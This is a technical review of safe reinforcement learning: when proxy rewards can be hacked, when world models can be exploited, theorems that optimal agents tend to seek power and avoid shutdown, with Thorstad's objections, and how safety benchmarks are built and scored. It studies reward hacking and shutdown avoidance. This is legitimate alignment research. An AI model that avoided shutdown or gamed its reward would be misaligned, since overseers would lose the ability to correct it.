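For the policy sets that matter most, a different argument avoids both problems. Each policy π gives a point (J₁(π), J₂(π)). These points form the value image from the discussion of cost budgets, which is convex for randomised policies in both finite and continuous MDPs. A pair of rewards is hackable if a downward-sloping line joins two of the points. If the image has any area, it contains a small disc and therefore two such points. The image of an unhackable pair therefore has no area and, because it is convex, lies on a straight line. If neither reward is trivial, this line slopes upwards, so the rewards are equivalent. Restricting the set to policies within ε of the best removes part of the image but leaves the rest convex. The result therefore holds in continuous MDPs with bounded rewards, even if no optimal policy exists.

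### Finite lists and deterministic policies

Interesting unhackable pairs do exist on a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing a reward R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every strict preference between policies. Just before the first reversal, some strict preference becomes a tie, so the reward at that point reverses none of R₁'s preferences but isn't equivalent to R₁.

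The original theorem required only that two policies on the list have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this isn't enough, because the gradual change may have to pass through a trivial reward. The visit counts must also not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and two non-trivial rewards can then only agree or disagree about which policy is better.

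A first reversal exists because the list of policies is finite. The proof uses only the values of these policies, so the state space can be continuous. An engineer choosing between ten finished controllers can therefore have a simpler proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two of them.

In a finite MDP, the theorem also covers the set of all deterministic stationary policies, of which the three-cell robot has 27. The theorem does not extend to deterministic policies in a non-atomic continuous MDP. By Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem, those policies attain the same set of value vectors as randomised ones, so every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions is hackable.

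Suppose a robot with only one state chooses a speed a between 0 and 1. The true reward is a, and the proxy is a or ½, whichever is larger. With deterministic policies, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy only ignores differences below ½. If the state is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 at every step, the robot can move at full speed when the state exceeds 0.6 and stand still otherwise. This policy's average true reward is 0.4 and its average proxy reward is 0.7. A constant speed of 0.6 earns 0.6 under both, so the two rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders.

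The table shows whether a non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable pair exists, leaving aside lists of policies whose visit counts lie on one line.

| Policy set | Finite MDP | Continuous MDP, non-atomic | Continuous MDP, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | No | No | No |
| Policies within ε of the best | No | No | No |
| Deterministic policies | Yes | No | In some cases |
| A finite list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

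Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if they disagree only slightly, or only about policies that training would never find.

### Planning with the wrong model

An agent can also have the right reward and the wrong transition kernel. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition kernels exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy π has a higher expected return than another policy π′ with one kernel and a lower expected return with the other. If one kernel is the agent's learned model and the other is the real environment, improving the policy in the model can make it worse in practice.

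The result parallels the one for rewards. On any policy set that contains an open set, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of kernels is exploitable. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof starts from the Bellman equation in matrix form,

V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π,

where P^π is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations with determinants, expresses each value as a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The agent that earned 1 per step until it left its state was a small example, with a value containing the term p/(1−γp). Such functions are analytic, which means that their behaviour in any small region fixes their behaviour everywhere.

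The rest of the proof compares the gradients of the two values. If some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other, the policies on either side of the starting point form an exploiting pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the gradients point in the same direction throughout it. Analyticity extends this to all policies, so the two kernels are equivalent.

Cramer's rule requires a finite matrix, but the value in a continuous MDP can be written as the discounted sum of the expected rewards at each step. When the agent mixes two policies with weight x, each term is a polynomial in x, and the sum is still analytic. The proof also uses facts about gradients and about sets of policies with equal value, which it derives in finitely many dimensions. The paper leaves continuous spaces to future work. The theorem for stationary policies is unproved in continuous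 MDPs, but I-γP is invertible in both finite and continuous MDPs, and nothing in the argument suggests that the theorem is false in the continuous case.

If policies may have memory, a short proof shows that the value image is again convex in any space. An agent can flip a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. Under each kernel, its value is the average of the two policies' values.

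The paper shows that a finite list of policies does not always have an interesting unexploitable pair. Its counterexample has three policies: one that earns 1 in every state, one that earns 0 in every state, and one in between. These policies have the same ranking under every transition kernel. The guarantee fails here only because no model can produce a wrong ranking, so the failure is harmless.

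Engineers usually search over the parameters of a network, and a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only a thin subset of a continuous MDP's policies, so neither open-set theorem applies. The gradient argument still applies if both values are differentiable in the parameters. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction or one of them is zero, some small change to the parameters raises one value and lowers the other. With thousands of parameters, the gradients would point in exactly the same direction only by coincidence, so it is more useful to ask how large the disagreement can be.

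### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore calls two kernels ε-exploitable if they disagree about two policies and each prefers its favourite by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two kernels' next-state distributions, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon. The kernels are not ε-exploitable on any policy set if h is at most

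H(ε,δ) = [ (1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11, or γ ≈ 0.91.

To see where the formula comes from, run one policy under both kernels and let the two runs share as much randomness as possible. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1−δ. They earn the same rewards until they separate, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The policy's two values therefore differ by at most

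Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

In an ε-exploitable pair, the difference must exceed ε for at least one of the two policies. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives H. The bound is tight. In the paper's example, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state and the other moves it out of that state with probability δ. The second kernel swaps the two actions.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so the formula is valid in continuous spaces, but it can be useless there. Suppose the noise-free point robot moves to x + a − 0.001, while its model predicts x + a. The two next positions are only a millimetre apart, but because they differ at all, their total variation distance is 1 and H = 1 + ε. For ε = 1, the discount factor can be at most ½. Even then, the guarantee would hold for any two models, however inaccurate, because at h = 1 + ε all rewards after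 the first step are worth at most ε in total.

A Lipschitz condition repairs this. Consider only policies under which two nearby robots never move further apart and their rewards differ by at most 1 per metre of distance. After t steps, the real and predicted positions are at most 0.001t apart, so the two values differ by at most

Σₜ γᵗ · 0.001t = 0.001 h(h−1).

For ε = 1, this allows an effective horizon of 32 instead of 2.

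The condition fails at the edge of a drop, where the pessimism is justified. Suppose the robot starts at x = 1 and earns 1 − x per step on solid ground, with γ = 0.9. In the model, a policy that moves it to x = 0 is worth 9, and one that moves it to x = ½ is worth 4.5. In reality, the first policy lands the robot a millimetre beyond the edge, where it falls and earns nothing, while the second still earns about 4.5. The first policy is therefore better by 4.5 in the model but worse by about 4.5 in reality, so no formula based on distance alone could have made a model with a one-millimetre error safe.

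Noise helps again, because if both the robot and its model have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variation distance is only about 0.004. The original formula then gives a horizon of about 17 for ε = 1, even beside the drop.

### Counting the goals that favour power

The power-seeking theorems concern agents whose goals are unknown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

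POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[ V⋆_R(s) − R(s) ],

where R is a random reward that depends only on the state, and V⋆_R is the optimal value under it. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down has a POWER of ½, because it stays in one state forever. A robot that can move in one step to any of k states and stay there has a POWER of k/(k+1), the expected maximum of k rewards.

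This result depends on the distribution of rewards. If only the shutdown state ever had a positive reward, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward, or any distribution over rewards, and count the outcomes of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

Suppose a robot maximises long-run average reward and can either shut down or enter a room with three spots, in any of which it can stay. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so entering the room is optimal in the other 18. In the general proof, if an assignment makes shutdown strictly optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one spot in the room makes entering the room optimal. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so entering the room is optimal under at least as many assignments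 as shutdown is.

The theorems extend this to larger environments in which one set of options contains a copy of another. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others reachable. For most ways of assigning rewards, an agent that maximises average reward therefore avoids immediate death. Turner and colleagues prove this only for optimal policies in finite MDPs, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

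### A measure over rewards on a continuum

Counting reassignments no longer works when there are infinitely many states. Infinitely many reassignments favour the room and infinitely many favour shutdown, and comparing the sizes of these sets does not show which behaviour is typical. Most reassignments also turn a smooth reward into one that is not measurable.

Independent random rewards are no better. The largest of infinitely many independent numbers between 0 and 1 is 1, so a robot confined to a millimetre of floor would have as much POWER as one that could roam a city. Dividing the space into a grid doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the cell size. If a room has three cells, it is preferable to shutdown under 75% of assignments of distinct rewards. Halving the width of the cells gives twelve cells and raises the figure to 92%, and further refinement brings it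 arbitrarily close to 100% for a room of any size.

An extension would need a probability distribution over bounded, measurable rewards and a replacement for the symmetry that counting provided. For a weak result, it is enough that the distribution stays the same when the rewards for shutdown and for a single spot x₀ in the room are swapped. Shutdown then has a higher reward than x₀ with probability at most ½, and a higher reward than the best spot in the room no more often than that. Long-run average reward therefore favours shutdown at most half the time.

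The probability depends on how smooth the rewards are. It is just below ½ if they hardly vary across the room, because the robot then gains little from choosing its spot, and close to zero if they vary rapidly. No distribution over reward functions is the natural choice mathematically, so anyone proving such a theorem must argue for one. Claims about optimal policies would also need the conditions given earlier for such policies to exist, or would have to use ε-optimal policies instead.

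*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems from optimal policies to a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be redirected by changing their parameters. This may offer a way around the problem. If a designer specifies a goal with ten weights, those weights have finitely many permutations even if the robot's positions form a continuum. The result would then depend on which ten features the designer chose.

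### Power in decision trees

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops rewards and discounting. An agent moves through a finite decision tree to one of finitely many outcomes and maximises expected utility. Its utilities are random, and every way of reassigning them to outcomes is equally likely. The agent's power is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about.

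If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch. If the first branch's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent chooses the first branch with probability 1. The second result depends on finiteness because it requires a set of lotteries with an interior. Over a continuum of outcomes, no set of lotteries has an interior in total variation distance, for the same reason that there were no open sets of policies.

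The weakest result carries over to continuous spaces without any measure over goals. If a robot that stays on can reproduce the effects of shutdown by doing nothing, staying on is at least as good as shutting down for every utility function over outcomes. This doesn't show that staying on is strictly better, or that the robot would give up even a little utility to stay on.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can cover all choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent chooses between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to ¼ and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first branch, where it avoids that outcome with probability 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where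 it gets that outcome with probability ¼ instead of 1/9. Which branch gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney concludes that such theorems predict most about agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power, which is attractive under almost any goal.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. One objection is that the theorems concern the wrong claim, because an agent can avoid shutdown, or put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, without wanting anything that harms people.

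Another objection is that the theorems' implications depend on how the model represents shutdown. If the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, the theorems imply that most reward assignments favour Dreamland. If this correctly predicts how agents behave, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states alike, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The same problem arises when a modeller divides a continuous room into a grid, because the number of states again depends on the modeller's choices.

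Thorstad also objects that reassigned rewards are weak evidence about the agent someone actually builds. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped, even though the swap is a permutation. Likewise, training might make some permutations far more likely than others.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some permutations more likely than others, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney responds to Thorstad's 2024 criticism and to similar work by Dmitri Gallow, but defends only the abstract claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, but adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the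 first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Thorstad's last objection applies equally to the weak result for continuous rooms. That result assumes that swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a spot in the room leaves their distribution unchanged. A designer who deliberately rewards a robot for accepting shutdown breaks that symmetry, so the theorem does not apply to that robot.

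## How continuous-control safety benchmarks are built and scored

Real robots only roughly satisfy the assumptions of safety theorems, so researchers also test learning methods in simulation. A benchmark is a fixed set of simulated tasks with agreed scoring rules, so researchers can use it to compare methods from different groups.

The AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) closely resemble the finite MDPs studied in theory. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. If the agent were alone on an 8-by-8 grid, there would be 64 states and 256 state-action pairs, few enough to list in a table. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that only one of these gridworlds measures safe exploration. Their suite, Safety Gym, has 18 tasks in which simulated robots take continuous actions. The simulator randomly rearranges the goals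 and obstacles before every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

The two suites also treat safety differently. In the gridworlds, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it behaved as the designer wanted. In Safety Gym, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost at every step, as in a CMDP. Safety Gym therefore tests whether an agent can obey a constraint it is given, but not how it behaves when the designer has failed to specify one.

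Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to include the cost in the reward as a penalty. First, a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Second, even the right penalty does not ensure safety during training. They also address the objection that a designer can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot's task.

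### One navigation task in full

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt Safety Gym on a newer version of its physics engine, MuJoCo, and added robots and tasks. In one of the simplest tasks with a constraint, a robot called Point drives around a plane, visiting goals and avoiding hazards. (It is unrelated to the point robot on a line.)

- **Action:** two numbers between −1 and 1. One is a force forwards or backwards, and the other sets the turning speed.
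- **Observation:** 60 numbers. Twelve come from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. The other 48 come from three simulated lidars, which measure distance in 16 directions each. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, each lidar detects only one class of object, here goals, hazards or vases.
- **Reward:** a small amount for progress towards the goal, and a bonus for reaching it. A new goal then appears at a random place.
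- **Cost:** 1 for each step inside a hazard, which is a circular area on the floor. The robot can drive straight through a hazard without slowing down or suffering damage.
- **Length and budget:** 1,000 steps per episode, with an average total cost of at most 25.

If the progress reward is the reduction in distance to the goal, its sum over a trip is the distance from start to finish, so driving back and forth earns nothing. The arena also contains a vase, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation it does not count towards the cost at this level, so a policy that moves it in every episode can still have a perfect safety score.

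In other navigation tasks, the robot must push a box, press buttons among moving objects, or drive fast around a circle whose edges lie outside the permitted area.

### What a budget of 25 permits

A budget of 25 allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. The budget applies to the average over episodes, so the robot may spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, or spend one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard and avoid hazards in the other 39. The probability that an episode contains a violation can therefore be anything up to 100%.

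State-wise safety would require zero cost in every episode. A budget of 0.01, which keeps the chance of a violation below 1%, is still 2,500 times stricter than a budget of 25.

The reported score also differs from the cost in the formal problem. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with discounted cost but report the undiscounted total over an episode. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that spends 2.5% of its steps in hazards, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of about 2.5. If the budget of 25 applied to discounted cost, the robot could spend 250 steps of each episode in hazards. A theorem that bounds discounted cost therefore doesn't guarantee that the reported total is within budget.

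In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns more reward the faster it moves, and each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1. Reward and safety do conflict in these tasks, since a learner without a constraint broke the limit for the four-legged robot Ant on about 94% of steps. But the tasks have no obstacles to discover, and the robot can be safe at every step by staying a little below the limit. The cost also doesn't depend on how far the robot exceeds the limit, so 25 steps just above it count the same as 25 steps at twice the limit.

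### Letting control theory compete

Methods with proofs often need the equations of motion, which Safety Gym does not provide. Yuan, Hall and colleagues' *safe-control-gym* (2021) supplies them for three small systems: a pole on a cart (four state variables), a quadrotor that moves only up and down (two), and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane (six). The task is either to hold a position or to follow a path.

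The suite supplies the dynamics as symbolic formulas, which software can differentiate. For the quadrotor that moves vertically, the formula is

z̈ = T/m − g,

where z is the height, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A linear-quadratic controller can use this directly, while a reinforcement learning algorithm can ignore it and learn from trial and error. Both can optimise the same objective, because the reward is the negative of the controller's quadratic cost.

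Constraints are also formulas, written c(x,u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u the action. They must hold at every step, so they express state-wise safety rather than a cumulative budget.

Finally, a user can disturb the system in a repeatable way, by changing masses and lengths, adding noise to commands or measurements, or pushing the robot with an external force. Suppose a controller assumes that a quadrotor has a mass of 1 kg, but its real mass is 1.1 kg. The thrust calculated for hovering is then too weak, and the quadrotor accelerates downwards at 0.89 m/s². A safety proof for the 1 kg model doesn't cover this mismatch, but a user can measure how much it matters by testing the controller on the benchmark.

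The systems are small enough for dynamic programming, so a researcher could compute the true safe set and compare a learned filter with it. This comparison is impossible for Safety Gym's robots. However, success on a cart and pole is weak evidence that a method will work on a humanoid.

### Faster simulation

Training runs can take hundreds of millions of steps. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) speeds them up by compiling the simulator and the learning algorithm to run together on a graphics processor. On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task. CRAX reached about 340,000 for a humanoid and about a million for two simpler robots, making it 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few simulations ran in parallel, but it ran out of memory beyond 256.

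Each control step in Ant lasts 0.05 seconds, so a standard run of 500 million steps corresponds to 289 days of continuous operation. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

The speed also makes it practical to repeat each experiment with different random seeds. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to agree, so a small experiment can look more reliable than it is.

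CRAX has eight tasks with three difficulty levels each. Four are derived from Safety-Gymnasium. In the other four, a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, a six-legged robot keeps certain feet off the ground, a two-legged robot steps between hazards, and an arm reaches for a target without crossing forbidden areas. The ceiling limits the height of the humanoid's centre of mass to 1.30 metres at the first level and 1.00 metre at the third.

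Some costs are graded. In the navigation tasks, the cost of entering a round hazard of radius r is proportional to max(0, 1 − d/r), where d is the distance to its centre. This cost rises gradually from zero at the edge, so it is Lipschitz continuous, as the error bounds for grids require. The cost of touching a solid obstacle still jumps on contact.

Every task has a budget of 25, although episode lengths differ. If an unsafe step costs 1, the budget allows 12.5% unsafe steps in the arm's 200-step episodes but only 1.25% in the 2,000-step velocity episodes. At the first level of the low-ceiling and path-between-hazards tasks, the budget doesn't constrain learners, because even one that ignored costs stayed within it.

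### Planning problems and household robots

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) contains nine problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In one, the agent decides which power stations to switch on and how much electricity each should generate. Its action therefore combines yes-or-no choices with real numbers, which robot benchmarks seldom require. The agent must also satisfy many constraints at once, such as the minimum time a station must stay on and the capacity of the power lines.

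In the suite's two chemical scheduling problems, when the policy chooses an impossible batch, the simulator reduces it to a feasible one and adds a cost for the difference. Because the simulator acts as a built-in shield, this part of the cost measures how much correction the policy needed, not the harm it did, and it makes little sense to compare it with a count of collisions.

Two benchmarks from 2026 concern robots that handle objects. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, measure physical damage in 32 household tasks. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. Excessive force reduces an object's health at each step by

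Λ · max(load − threshold, 0),

where Λ and the threshold depend on the material. Suppose a glass has a threshold of 20 and Λ = 0.5. A grip with a load of 60 removes 20 points per step and destroys the glass in five steps, while a grip with a load of 19 never harms it. Heat and liquids cause damage in a similar way in one of the two simulators that the benchmark uses. Unlike a count of unsafe steps, health records severity, and the damage is permanent.

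*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. It sorts episodes into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. An ordinary success rate would count an episode as a success even if the robot struck someone before delivering a cup.

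The benchmark also records near misses. Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 5 centimetres from a hot pan, and the next 3 centimetres are a warning zone. A hand at 6 centimetres breaks no rule, but it incurs some cost and adds to the risk exposure time, which is the number of steps the hand spends in the warning zone or closer. A robot that repeatedly passes close to the pan scores worse than one that keeps its distance, even if neither touches it. The benchmark also varies the scene, the wording of the instruction and the image separately, so a researcher can see which change makes the robot less safe.

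### Scores and what they hide

The usual scores are as follows.

- Return is the total reward per episode, averaged over episodes.
- Cost is the total cost per episode, averaged in the same way. Ji and colleagues also divide it by the budget, so that 1 means exactly on budget.
- Violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. Some papers use the share of unsafe steps instead.
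- Cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training.

Suppose a researcher runs three policies for 100 episodes each, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost of 1 per unsafe step.

| Policy | Unsafe behaviour | Average cost | Violation rate | Highest cost in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clips the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| B | Stays in a hazard throughout 2 episodes | 20 | 2% | 1,000 |
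| C | Hits a person at full speed in 5 episodes, for one step each | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |

All three meet a budget of 25. On average cost, A and B are indistinguishable and C looks by far the safest. On violation rate, B ranks first. Only a measure of severity, such as damage, would show that C is the most dangerous.

Tests with few episodes can also miss rare failures. If B fails in 2% of episodes, there is an 82% chance that ten test episodes contain no failure, which makes its measured cost zero. Tomilin and colleagues average over 128 test episodes, which lowers that chance to about 8%. Lyu and colleagues use 50 episodes for each combination of model, task and setting. If none of the 50 is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe episodes could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

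Scores measured after training don't show how often an agent violated constraints while learning. OpenAI's release notice, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints while they train. Yet *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's return and cost. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, computed from all of the agent's training steps, because separate test runs leave out the mistakes it makes while exploring.

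The cost rate is also an average, so low-cost episodes can offset episodes that exceed the budget. If the budget is 25 per episode, an agent whose cost is 50 per episode in the first half of training and zero in the second has the same average as an agent that stays at 25 throughout. Tomilin and colleagues therefore average only the excess over the budget and divide it by the budget. This score is 0.5 for the first agent, and it is zero only if the measured cost never exceeded the budget.

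### Where simulators and theorems part ways

Some theoretical assumptions hold in these simulators, but three others commonly fail. One that holds is the existence theorems' assumption that actions come from a closed, bounded set, which Point's two controls satisfy, for example.

Contacts break the assumption of smooth dynamics. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and stops on contact. If it reaches the wall just before the end of a time step, its next velocity is zero, but if it had started a millimetre further back, its next velocity would still be 1 metre per second. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is then at least 1,000, and many regret and safe-exploration bounds become useless. Legged robots make and break contact with the floor at every stride, so a theorem can't set contacts aside as rare events.

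Real contacts are also abrupt, so here the theory is less realistic than the simulator. But simulators also differ from one another. Tomilin and colleagues note that CRAX's physics engine resolves contacts differently from the standard version of MuJoCo and doesn't yet support every type of collision. When they trained Ant on closely matched versions of the velocity task, it reached a similar final reward in both, but took about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

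Many theorems also assume random transitions, often with a density. In the navigation tasks, the layout and the position of each new goal are the main sources of randomness. The physics engine is normally deterministic between goals, so two kinds of result are not useful here: the theorem that deterministic policies suffice under a cost budget, and error bounds based on total variation distance. But a policy may avoid every violation with certainty, which would be impossible with unbounded noise. A perfect record in such a simulator is therefore weaker evidence that a robot would be safe in gusty wind.

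Adding noise to the actions, as safe-control-gym allows, only partly fixes this. The vertical quadrotor has two state variables but only one action, its thrust. If the noise is constant within a step, all possible next states lie on a line in the plane of height and velocity. No single state has positive probability, so the transition is non-atomic, but it has no density in the plane. If the quadrotor starts a millimetre higher, the line shifts, and the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is 1.

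Most of the theorems assume that the policy observes the full state. Point's lidar has limited range and gives one distance per direction for each class of object, so it doesn't detect a hazard directly behind another. Two different layouts can produce the same 60 numbers but require different actions. The best policy may need to remember hazards it saw earlier, but Ji and colleagues train networks without memory. Balaji and colleagues model their household tasks as partially observed from the start. Safe-control-gym is closer to the theory, since its controllers receive the full state unless the user adds measurement noise.

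The simulators can also favor irreversible accidents, because ending an episode stops costs from accumulating. In CRAX, an episode ends when the humanoid falls. If each step over the limit in the velocity task costs 1, a humanoid that sprints from the first step and falls at step 20 incurs a cost of at most 20. It meets the budget in every episode, although it would lose most of the reward it could have earned by staying upright. The task with a path between hazards avoids this problem by adding an extra cost for a fall.

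## What the benchmark results show

Most of the learning methods in benchmark studies belong to one of two families. Lagrangian methods penalise cost with a weight that they adjust during training, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and similar methods limit how far each update can change the policy. Both handle continuous actions by having a network output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the robot draws its action.

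### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of episodes, it estimates two advantages for every action the robot took, A_r(s,a) for reward and A_c(s,a) for cost. Let ρ be the new probability density of the action divided by the old one. The policy update maximises the batch average of

min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A }, where A = A_r − λA_c.

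The clip function cuts ρ off at 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier, so the policy changes gradually. As in D-PGPD, the multiplier rises when the policy is over budget:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d) },

where Ĵ_c is the average cost per episode in the batch. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, pass this step through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent ones. The first step then has the same size however far the cost is from the budget.

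The price rises only after the robot has incurred the cost, so nothing in the rule keeps a training run within budget.

### CPO and its bound

Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed CPO in 2017. It estimates the cost of a new policy π from data that the old policy π_k collected:

L_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + (1/(1−γ)) E[ A_c(s,a) ],

where J_c is the expected discounted cost, the states come from the old policy's occupancy measure and the actions from the new policy. CPO maximises the corresponding estimate for reward, subject to L_c(π) ≤ d and a trust region. The trust region requires that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action distributions, averaged over states, be at most δ. For Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence in a state is |Δμ|²/(2σ²), where Δμ is the change in the mean action. With δ = 0.01, the mean can move by about 0.14σ in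 a typical state. A deterministic policy could not change at all, because the KL divergence between two different fixed actions is infinite.

The estimate L_c would be exact if the states came from the new policy's occupancy measure. A bound on the error takes three steps:

1. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of δ limits the average total variation distance between the two action distributions to √(δ/2).
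2. The integrated absolute difference between the two occupancy measures is then at most 2γ/(1−γ) times √(δ/2).
3. Let E be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. Multiplying by E/(1−γ) gives the largest possible error in L_c.

The new policy therefore satisfies

J_c(π) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γE/(1−γ)².

This argument doesn't require finitely many states or actions. But with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and E = 0.1, the allowance on top of the budget is 140, which is more than the discounted cost of 100 for a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

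Even this weak guarantee applies only to the exact update. CPO's implementation departs from it in several ways:

- It replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear functions of the network's parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. A step that meets the approximate constraints can break the real ones.
- It estimates the advantages from a finite batch of episodes. Before accepting a step, it checks the constraints again and shortens the step if necessary, but this check uses the same batch.
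- If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost and ignores the reward. The bound assumes L_c(π) ≤ d, so it doesn't cover these steps.

In a continuous space, nobody can measure E from samples either, since it is a maximum over all states.

Recovery steps can also cause a lasting loss of reward. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which one action leads to a second state that earns a reward, where the agent can choose a safe action or a costly one. The best policy goes there and then acts safely. With a budget of zero, a policy that starts out choosing at random is over budget, so CPO begins with recovery. CPO never raises the probability of going to the second state above its starting value, because doing so would increase the cost as long as the agent sometimes takes the costly action there.

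Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves room to improve the reward. For example, if the current cost is 20, the lowest cost available in the trust region is 16, and β = 0.75, the new policy must have a cost of 17 or less. They prove that for β below 1, the exact update converges to the best zero-cost policy in a finite MDP, if a zero-cost policy exists. Their proof uses a limit point of the sequence of policies. A limit point always exists in a finite MDP because the policies form a compact set, but one may not exist in a continuous MDP.

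### Different rankings for reward and safety

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten random seeds each. In each of these 24 settings, the winner is the algorithm with the highest reward among those whose average cost is below the limit of 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy is over budget | 8 | 71% |
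| FOCOPS | Solves nearly the same problem as CPO with simpler computations | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a multiplier, also using trends in cost | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |

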